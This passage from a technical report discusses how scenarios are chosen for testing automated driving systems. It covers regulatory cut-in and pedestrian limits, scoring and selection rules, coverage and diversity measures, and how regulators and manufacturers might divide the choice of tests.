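A regulator can also work out in advance what is avoidable and publish the answer as a formula. The version of UN Regulation 157 that took effect in January 2023 requires the system to avoid a collision with a car that cuts in if

TTC > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

Under UNECE's text, the TTC is measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. Germany explained the reasons for the cut-in rule in February 2020, but the UN working party on automated vehicles was still discussing the terms of the formula, according to GRVA's *ALKS* (2020).

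The EU cut-in limit for most vehicles has the same form as the UN formula, but its delay and brake build-up add 0.25 seconds instead of 0.35.

| Closing speed | UN Regulation 157 | EU regulation | Gap at the UN limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.2 s | 1.1 s | 12 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.0 s | 1.9 s | 40 m |

The EU rule is slightly stricter because the ADS has to cope with cut-ins that leave it a tenth of a second less. Both rules have the same 0.72-second visibility condition, but the UN rule also assumes that the other driver keeps a steady speed, so its formula doesn't cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes.

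The EU regulation adds that an ADS must meet its cut-in limits "independently of environmental conditions". Taken literally, this is impossible on ice by braking alone. At the limit, the ego vehicle needs to brake at 6 m/s² whatever the closing speed, but a typical icy road allows only about 1.5 m/s². Driving more slowly doesn't help, because the limit shrinks with the closing speed. The manufacturer would have to exclude icy roads from the operational design domain (ODD), or design the vehicle to steer round the other car or to stay far enough from neighbouring traffic that nobody can cut in so close.

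For people who cross in front of the vehicle, the limits are speeds instead of times:

| Who crosses | What the EU regulation requires in towns and on rural roads |
| --- | --- |
| A visible pedestrian at up to 5 km/h | No collision, at vehicle speeds up to 60 km/h |
| A visible cyclist at up to 15 km/h | No collision, at vehicle speeds up to 60 km/h |
| A pedestrian or cyclist hidden from view | At least 20 km/h less speed at impact |

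The 5 km/h limit on pedestrian speed is low. The pedestrian in the concrete left-turn scenario walks slightly faster, at 1.4 m/s (5.04 km/h), and a child running after a ball moves much faster. UN Regulation 157 uses the same limit and requires the system to avoid the collision only if the impact would be within 0.2 m of the middle of the vehicle.

The rule for hidden pedestrians is stricter than it looks because it has no minimum distance. If somebody steps out from behind a van 5 m ahead of the ego vehicle, braking at 6 m/s² with the EU regulation's delays can achieve the required 20 km/h reduction only if the vehicle is travelling at about 23 km/h or less. An ADS that passes parked vans at 50 km/h can't meet the requirement, however quickly it reacts.

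### Whether such limits excuse the hard cases

One objection to all these limits is that they release the ADS from responsibility when driving gets difficult. A manufacturer could tune its system to avoid a cut-in at 1.2 seconds and do nothing about one at 1.1. Testers would not discover this if they dropped the scenarios classed as "unpreventable".

Regulations partly cover what an ADS must do when it can't avoid a collision. Under UN Regulation 157, a system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy when a case falls outside the limits. The European Commission lets an ADS switch from avoiding a collision to reducing its severity only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer. Neither rule specifies how much speed the ADS must lose in an unavoidable cut-in, although this can make a large difference. In a cut-in at a closing speed of 20 m/s with a 30 m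 gap (a TTC of 1.5 seconds), an ADS that brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds still hits the other car, but at about 11 m/s and with less than a third of the energy it would have without braking. Testers should therefore keep some unavoidable cases in the catalogue and score them by impact speed.

A deeper problem is that the formula takes the ADS's chosen speed as given, so an ADS can make the test easier to pass by driving faster. Suppose the ego vehicle is passing a slow queue and a car pulls out 30 m ahead. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the TTC is 3 seconds and the ADS must avoid the collision. At 20 m/s, the TTC is 1.5 seconds and the UN rule no longer requires it to.

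Reference drivers can have the same weakness. In the study of near-crashes, each model took over at the speed the human driver had chosen. In Waymo's tests with crossing pedestrians, changing how the ADS approached also changed when the reference driver began to react. A model that takes over after a bad approach may be unable to avoid the crash, although a careful driver would never have got into that position.

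The EU regulation rightly covers this in its rules for normal driving, which require safe speeds and anticipation of people who might cross or cut in. Passing the cut-in test therefore means little unless somebody also checks how the vehicle drives on the approach. A tester can do this by starting the reference driver several seconds earlier, before the other road user does anything unexpected, and letting it choose its own speed.

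The cut-in and crossing limits don't apply to automated parking, where the European Commission requires the car to avoid every collision in its path. At parking speeds, the car can almost always slow down in time. The Commission kept the limits for other vehicles, and the same requirement would probably be impossible to meet on a motorway.

### A freeway closure where nothing was hit

This section has so far assumed that road users might collide. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

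Conflict measures could easily miss an event like this. A worker standing 3 m to the side of a car's path has an infinite TTC under the usual definition, because they are not on a collision course. PET cannot be calculated if nobody else passes through the same piece of road. A reference driver has no collision to prevent. Testing that covers only conflicts started by others would also leave the event out, because the automated cars were the ones that behaved unexpectedly, at least to the police and anyone working behind the barrier.

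It was still a serious failure. People who work in a closed lane rely on traffic staying out of it and may step into the road without looking. The next car to enter might have encountered someone doing so. Roadworks are also a routine part of freeway driving, so the closure was not unusual.

The EU regulation lists roadworks, road safety officers and police among the things an ADS must detect and respond to in normal driving, so entering the closure would be a fault even without a near miss. Testers who select scenarios by conflict need a separate category for places where a vehicle must not go. In such a test, the ADS fails as soon as it crosses the boundary, even if nobody is inside the closed area. The tester can then vary how early the cones come into view, whether a patrol car blocks one lane or all lanes, and whether an officer's signals contradict the lane markings.

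## Combining the criteria into one selection rule

A tester who has measured conflicts, traffic, weather and unexpected behaviour still needs a rule to turn the measurements into a list of tests. Different rules can lead to opposite choices. The table gives four examples with invented figures. Exposure is the probability of meeting the scenario in one kilometre of driving, and the chance of a crash is per encounter.

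| Scenario | Exposure | Chance of a crash | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A driver cuts in without signalling in dense traffic | 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ |
| The ego vehicle turns left across a heavy flow | 10⁻⁴ | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A hidden pedestrian steps out in the rain | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A deer runs out in fog on an empty road | 10⁻⁷ | 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

Requiring heavy traffic selects the cut-in and the left turn, while requiring a crash chance of at least 0.5 selects the pedestrian and the deer, so no scenario meets both criteria. Multiplying how often each scenario occurs per kilometre by its crash chance ranks the scenarios in the order shown, from one crash in 100,000 km for the cut-in to one in about 11 million km for the deer.

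### Requiring all the criteria, or any one of them

The strictest rule selects a scenario only if it meets all four criteria. The loosest selects it if it meets any of them.

| Scenario | Frequent conflicts | Heavy traffic | Bad weather | Unexpected action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-in | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Left turn | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pedestrian | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deer | No | No | Yes | Yes |

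None of the scenarios meets all four criteria, but each meets at least two, so requiring all four would leave the catalogue empty, while requiring only one would exclude nothing. Across all driving, if each criterion held a tenth of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together 0.01% of the time and at least one would hold about 34% of the time. The criteria aren't independent in practice, since heavy traffic brings more conflicts, but requiring all four would still exclude the deer scenario, which needs an empty road and so can't meet the traffic criterion.

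If a scenario must meet three of the four criteria, only the cut-in qualifies, and it is the least likely of the four scenarios to end in a crash. Counting criteria also treats moderate rain and a blizzard the same once both exceed the threshold.

Combining criteria makes more sense within a single scenario. In DGITM's French guidance, the worst case combines high speed with poor visibility. Suppose an ADS detects a stationary obstacle at 80 m in clear air and at 25 m in fog, and takes half a second to start braking at 6 m/s². It needs about 31 m to stop from 60 km/h and 10 m from 30 km/h. It will hit the obstacle at 60 km/h in fog, but testing speed and visibility separately would miss this because it will pass at 60 km/h in clear air and at 30 km/h in fog.

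As in tests on ice, however, the tester should let the ADS choose its own speed. The speed of an oncoming car is a better value to make extreme, because the ADS can't control it and some people drive fast in fog.

### A points score for simulated crashes

A points score lets a scenario qualify without meeting every criterion. Zhao and colleagues use one to grade the output of SG-CADVLM, their program for turning crash reports into simulated scenarios.

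| Measure | Limit | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of interactions that end in a collision | Above 0.3 | 5 |
| Lowest time to collision (TTC) | Below 1.0 s | 5 |
| Lowest post-encroachment time (PET) | Below 1.5 s | 4 |
| Smallest distance between vehicles | Below 2.0 m | 3 |

A total of 10 or more makes a scenario critical, 6 to 9 makes it high-risk and 3 to 5 makes it moderate. The weights are less precise than they look, because giving each measure one point would produce almost the same classes. Meeting any one limit makes a scenario moderate, meeting two makes it high-risk and meeting three makes it critical. The exception is a scenario that meets the limits for collisions and TTC, which together reach 10 and make it critical.

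The measures also overlap. When two vehicles collide, the distance between them and their TTC both fall to zero, so a scenario with enough collisions gets at least 13 of the 17 points for the same events. The TTC formula divides distance by relative speed without checking whether the vehicles are on a collision course. Two cars that pass safely in opposite directions, each at 50 km/h, therefore have a TTC below 1 s once they are within about 28 m. Weather, traffic volume and unexpected behaviour earn no points.

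Zhao and colleagues applied the score to scenarios their program generated from 109 American crash reports. Of these, 73.4% were rated critical and 14.7% high-risk, compared with 14.7% and 16.5% of scenarios from Omnitester, an earlier program. They attribute the higher share of critical scenarios to scripting each vehicle's behaviour directly instead of only giving it a route, which brings the vehicles closer together. This is good evidence that the program produces close encounters, but it doesn't show how often an ADS would meet them.

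Another weakness of any points total is that a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. If a tester gives three points for heavy traffic, three for rain and five for a hidden pedestrian, a traffic jam in the rain scores six, while a child hidden behind a van on a dry, quiet street scores only five.

### Exposure times challenge

Multiplying avoids this, because a scenario that never happens or never causes trouble scores zero. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* defines the criticality of a scenario x as

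V(x) = P(S | x) × P(x).

P(x) is the exposure, the probability that scenario x occurs on the road. P(S | x) is the challenge, the probability that an event S, such as a crash, follows once the scenario has begun. For a cut-in, x can be just two numbers, the gap and the relative speed when the other car changes lanes.

In this method, the operational design domain (ODD) fixes the number of lanes, the type of road and the weather. To compare a wet scenario with a dry one, a tester therefore has to include the probability of rain in the exposure. If a twentieth of all driving is in rain, leaving it out makes the wet scenario with the hidden pedestrian look 20 times as common as it is.

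The tester measures exposure by counting how often each combination of gap and speed occurs in recordings of everyday driving, and measures challenge in simulation. The tester usually has no exact model of the ADS, so the simulation uses a stand-in driver model. Little driving data from automated vehicles was public in 2019, so the method fits the stand-in to human drivers. The argument for this is that the situations people find difficult are a natural baseline and that developers train many systems to imitate people. Waymo's record gives some reason for doubt, because a human stand-in would place many of the tests at intersections, where Waymo's cars have had few injury crashes.

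Most combinations have a challenge of zero, which gives a computer search no hint of where to look next. The search therefore starts with a substitute that adds a scaled measure of the lowest TTC to the distance from common driving situations. From each critical scenario it finds, it spreads out to the neighbouring ones until V drops below a threshold. In its simpler form, the threshold is

m × (sum of V over all scenarios) / (number of scenarios),

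where m is at least 1. With m = 1, a scenario enters the library if its V is above average. For the four examples, the sum is 1.56 × 10⁻⁵ and the average 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, so the cut-in and the left turn get in. With m = 2, only the cut-in does. A larger m makes the library smaller but can make the estimated crash rate less certain.

Scenarios outside the library still get a few runs in case the stand-in's estimates for them are wrong. Their recommended combined share of the runs equals their share of the total V, here 3.8%, and is split equally among them. Out of 1,000 runs, the cut-in would get about 641, the left turn 321, and the pedestrian and the deer 19 each. If the tester weights each result by real exposure, a poor stand-in makes the estimated crash rate noisier, but the estimate is still right on average.

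A probability can't be greater than 1, so a scenario's product can't exceed its exposure. Even if every encounter with the hidden pedestrian ended in a crash, that scenario's product would be 10⁻⁶, only a fifth of the left turn's. Exposure often varies over many more orders of magnitude than challenge, in which case it largely determines the ranking. This ranking is correct for estimating how many crashes a fleet will have. It is less helpful for finding faults, because 19 runs are enough to detect an ADS that always hits the pedestrian but too few to reliably distinguish a 40% failure rate from a 60% one.

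A tester who wants more even scores could use the square root of exposure instead. The four scores would then be 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, 5.0 × 10⁻⁴, 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, close enough to justify similar numbers of runs. These scores no longer estimate crashes, so the tester should present them as a decision about how to divide test time.

### Adding harm and unfinished manoeuvres

In the product, a scraped bumper and a death each count as one crash. ISO 26262, the international standard on failures in vehicle electronics, assesses risk by severity, exposure and controllability, which is how likely the driver is to prevent the injury. The 2019 method is partly based on this scheme but omits a separate factor for severity.

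The Dutch researcher Erwin de Gelder and colleagues calculate risk as expected injuries per hour of driving, using recorded traffic for exposure and simulation for what happens in an encounter. In simplified form,

risk = exposure × chance of a crash × expected harm per crash.

Suppose the chance that a crash causes a serious injury is 1% for the cut-in, 5% for the left turn, 30% for the pedestrian and 2% for the deer. In units of 10⁻⁷ per kilometre, the risks of serious injury are then 1.0, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.02. The cut-in drops from first place to third, behind the left turn and the pedestrian. Unlike a ranking, such figures can be added up over all types of scenario to give a total that an authority can compare with a target like the EU's example of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

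S can also include events other than crashes. According to the 2019 paper, an overcautious vehicle may pass every safety test and still miss its motorway exit because it never finds a gap it will accept. In the left turn across heavy traffic, an ADS that waits forever has no chance of crashing, so a library based only on crashes would exclude the scenario. The library would keep it if S also included failing to complete the turn within, say, two minutes.

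### Moving each threshold

Whatever the rule, the tester should raise and lower each threshold to see which scenarios are added or dropped. Suppose the roads in the four examples carry 1,200, 900, 150 and 5 vehicles an hour.

| Rule | Stricter limit | Starting limit | Looser limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum vehicles per hour | 1,000: cut-in | 600: cut-in, left turn | 100: all but the deer |
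| Minimum chance of a crash | 0.6: deer | 0.5: pedestrian, deer | 0.05: all but the cut-in |
| Minimum product | 7 × 10⁻⁶: cut-in | 10⁻⁶: cut-in, left turn | 10⁻⁷: all but the deer |

The pedestrian scenario is exactly on the 0.5 limit, so raising the limit to 0.51 would remove it. Nobody can estimate a crash chance that precisely, so testers should keep a scenario this close to the limit. A small change in the limit would not remove the left turn under the product rule, because its score is five times the starting limit.

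Errors in the exposure figures can matter more than the choice of limit. Estimating exposure to within 20% takes about 100 encounters, which would require 100 million km of recordings for the hidden pedestrian and a billion km for the deer. A tester with one million km of recordings would expect to see the pedestrian scenario once, but has a 37% chance of not seeing it at all. In that case its estimated exposure would be zero, and so would the product, however dangerous the scenario is. The rarest scenarios therefore need an exposure figure from another source, such as crash records, or a guaranteed place in the catalogue.

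Published sensitivity tests don't always cover the selection rule. Zhao and colleagues tried seven values of a setting that controls how closely their program follows the crash report, but they did not vary the points or the cut-offs. Raising the weight of PET from 4 to 5 would reclassify every scenario that meets only the TTC and PET limits from high-risk to critical.

### Whether the catalogue covers enough

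A stable rule can still leave out whole types of situation. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners at a large car company what they most needed to know about testing. Four people proposed 12 questions, and five people rated them on a scale of 1 to 5. The two top-rated questions, tied at 4.4, both concerned end-to-end systems, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions. One was how such a design changes testing, and the other was how to argue that the testing is complete.

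The researchers then searched for answers and kept 17 of 1,389 papers. Sixteen are about generating critical scenarios and one is about completeness. Five raters at one company can't represent the whole industry, and the search terms affect the count. Still, researchers seem to have many ways to produce another hard scenario but few ways to show that a collection of them is sufficient.

The most direct way to measure coverage is to tick off a list of types. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, did this for 90,000 short clips from a fleet of automated vehicles, using 68 types of conflict from a large American study of everyday driving. They used most of an initial 10,000 labelled clips to train a model that reads images and text, which then labelled the other 80,000. A much smaller model, also called SCOUT, learned to reproduce those labels from data the vehicle's software had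 already computed.

| Who or what labels the clips | Time per clip | Time for 90,000 clips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person | 10–15 minutes | 15,000–22,500 hours |
| The image-and-text model | 69.4 s | 1,735 hours |
| SCOUT | 7.3 s | 183 hours |

The larger model scored 0.84 and SCOUT 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. SCOUT did worst on conflicts with turning vehicles. It missed 28% of them, and 21% of those it reported were false alarms. The false alarms are the more serious problem for coverage, because a tester may mark a type of left turn as covered when the fleet has never encountered it. Someone should review the clips of any type that appears only a few times.

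A mostly automated tool produced the first 10,000 labels, which Yildiz and colleagues treat as human judgements, so these scores largely measure agreement with another program.

The list also doesn't cover two of the four example scenarios. It leaves out events that involve a single driver, such as a collision with a pedestrian or a deer. It also leaves out weather, so a fleet could encounter all 68 types without driving in the rain. Adding three levels of traffic and four types of weather would turn the 68 types into 816 combinations, many of them probably empty.

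### Avoiding a hundred versions of the same crash

A search for the most dangerous scenarios tends to return many that are nearly identical. Two cut-ins with starting gaps of 20 and 21 m may both rank near the top, but the second adds very little. Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, deal with this by comparing scenarios at their most dangerous moment. They use two angles: the difference between the directions in which the two road users are heading, and the direction of the other road user as seen from the ego vehicle. The distance between two scenarios is

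√(w₁ · Δθ² + w₂ · Δφ²),

where Δθ and Δφ are the differences in these angles and w₁ and w₂ are weights. A cut-in just ahead and a pedestrian crossing just ahead differ by about 90 degrees in heading, or 1.57 radians, while two cut-ins with different starting gaps may hardly differ at all. The search groups similar scenarios together and carries the most dangerous member of each group into the next round, so a large family of cut-ins can't crowd out everything else.

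Comparing scenarios at the dangerous moment is better than comparing their starting values, because different starting values often lead to the same collision. But angles don't show why the crash happened. If the ego vehicle hits a pedestrian once because of spray and once because of a parked van, the two scenarios may have identical angles but need different repairs. Testers should therefore also compare the causes, or they will discard one scenario as a duplicate.

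Javanmardi and colleagues measure the diversity of a whole set by the average distance between its members, but this average can miss gaps in the set. If only the heading varies, a large set spread evenly over all directions has an average distance of 90 degrees. A large set split equally between head-on encounters and encounters with vehicles going the same way has the same average, although it contains no crossing traffic. Counting the directions with no encounters would reveal this gap.

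Their danger score is also rather simple. If the road users don't collide, it depends only on the smallest distance between two points that represent them. If they do collide, it is half the collision speed. A collision at walking pace therefore scores higher than a miss by half a metre at 100 km/h. The score doesn't include exposure, so the method is better suited to finding different kinds of failure than to deciding how many tests each should get.

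### Measuring the dangerous share of all scenarios

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, leave out exposure because good data on rare behaviour is hard to collect. They treat every possible scenario as a point in a space and measure what share of that space is dangerous. They call this share a volume, meaning geometric volume rather than traffic volume.

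In the car-following version, the starting gap ranges from 5 to 100 m, the speeds from 0 to 40 m/s, and the acceleration from −4 to 2 m/s². A computer samples up to a million scenarios, with every combination equally likely, and counts a scenario as dangerous if the TTC falls to 1 s or less. With a simple model of automated following, 3.6% of scenarios lasting 0.2 s were dangerous, compared with 17.2% of those lasting 5 s. Longer scenarios allow more time for danger to arise, so testers can compare these percentages only between scenarios of the same duration.

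The parameter ranges matter just as much. Extending the maximum gap from 100 to 195 m would double the size of the space but add hardly any dangerous scenarios, since most of those have short gaps. The dangerous share would therefore fall by about half, even with the same vehicle.

Zhou and colleagues argue that this measure ranks good vehicles in roughly the same order as their crash rates would, because such vehicles differ only in rare, borderline cases. This argument holds only if those cases have similar probabilities, but the exposures in the four examples differ by a factor of 10,000. If the cut-in and deer regions of the space are equally large, a vehicle that fails only in the cut-in gets the same score as one that fails only with the deer, although the first will encounter the situation it fails in 10,000 times as often.

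Zhou and colleagues also ranked six production vehicles, using models of how each follows the car ahead. The safest-ranked vehicle aims for the shortest time gap of the six, 0.47 s, but reacts most strongly to differences in speed. They conclude that, with good control, a vehicle can keep short gaps and still be safe. The choice of measure probably also affected the ranking, since TTC does not reflect the danger of a short gap at equal speeds. At 30 m/s, 0.47 s is only 14 m, and a measure based on time headway might have ranked this vehicle last.

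The dangerous share is useful for comparing two versions of the same software when exposure data is unavailable. It can't replace exposure in a selection rule because it gives a common cut-in and a rare event the same weight.

### Comparing generated crashes with real ones

Computer-generated scenarios may also differ from anything that happens on the road. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi compared 282 real collisions of automated vehicles in California with 1,049 simulated ones from DeepScenario, a public collection of driving scenarios. They excluded reports in which a person was driving the automated vehicle.

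| | Real collisions | Simulated collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear weather | 86.5% | 50.8% |
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Daylight | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Vehicle and pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

The difference in rain is weak evidence of how dangerous rain is, because DeepScenario used only sunny and rainy weather, in about equal shares. Its lead developer told the researchers that computing time and the simulator had limited the choice. The simulator could not produce snow, for example, and it sometimes threw a car into the air after a collision.

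The simulated collisions looked more realistic when examined individually. The researchers described each collision by its weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and collision type. Of the 24 combinations in the simulated set, 17 had an exact match among the 40 in the real set, and the other seven were fairly close to a real combination. But these categories are very coarse, so two rear-end collisions on a clear, dry day count as identical even if one happened at 5 km/h and the other at 100 km/h.

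About 61 of the simulated collisions involved a pedestrian in the rain, and none of the real ones did. The simulated ones could still be realistic, because a type that makes up 1% of real collisions would be missing from a sample of 282 about 6% of the time. Song and colleagues had no figures on how much the companies had driven in each kind of weather, so they couldn't say whether rain makes a collision more likely.

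A catalogue for finding faults shouldn't copy the real mix of collisions, since nearly two-thirds of it would be rear-end collisions. It is more useful to check whether each simulated event could physically happen, with realistic speeds, reactions and grip. A tester who knows the real exposures can correct a distorted mix by weighting the results, but weighting can't correct a physically impossible event, such as a car flying into the air.

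### Dividing the choice between regulator and manufacturer

DGITM proposes that the regulator choose representative families of scenarios and the manufacturer justify the severe cases. This division is sensible because the regulator can see traffic and crash records for all vehicles, while the manufacturer knows more about the weaknesses of its own ADS. It also avoids using a single threshold to choose between the cut-in and the deer. If the regulator includes animals on rural roads as a family, some tests will cover the deer even though its product is the lowest of the four.

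One risk is that a manufacturer will choose severe cases its vehicle can pass. Publishing a fixed list of tests wouldn't solve this, because a developer can train a vehicle specifically for tests known in advance, as *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* warns. It would be better for the manufacturer to declare a range for each parameter and for the authority to draw concrete scenarios from those ranges after the software is final.

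Li and colleagues objected in 2025 to tests with unavoidable crashes. The severe end of a family should therefore be close to the hardest case that a reference driver can still avoid, with a few unavoidable cases scored by impact speed. For the hidden pedestrian, the manufacturer could start with a sight distance of 40 m and shorten it in steps until the reference driver can only just avoid the crash.

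The steps in between also matter, because Li and colleagues found inconsistent behaviour in most of the autopilots they tested. An ADS might stop for a pedestrian who appears 18 m ahead because it brakes at once, yet hit one at 25 m because it tries to steer around her. A manufacturer who justifies only the 18 m case has not shown that the ADS handles the rest of the scenario family safely.
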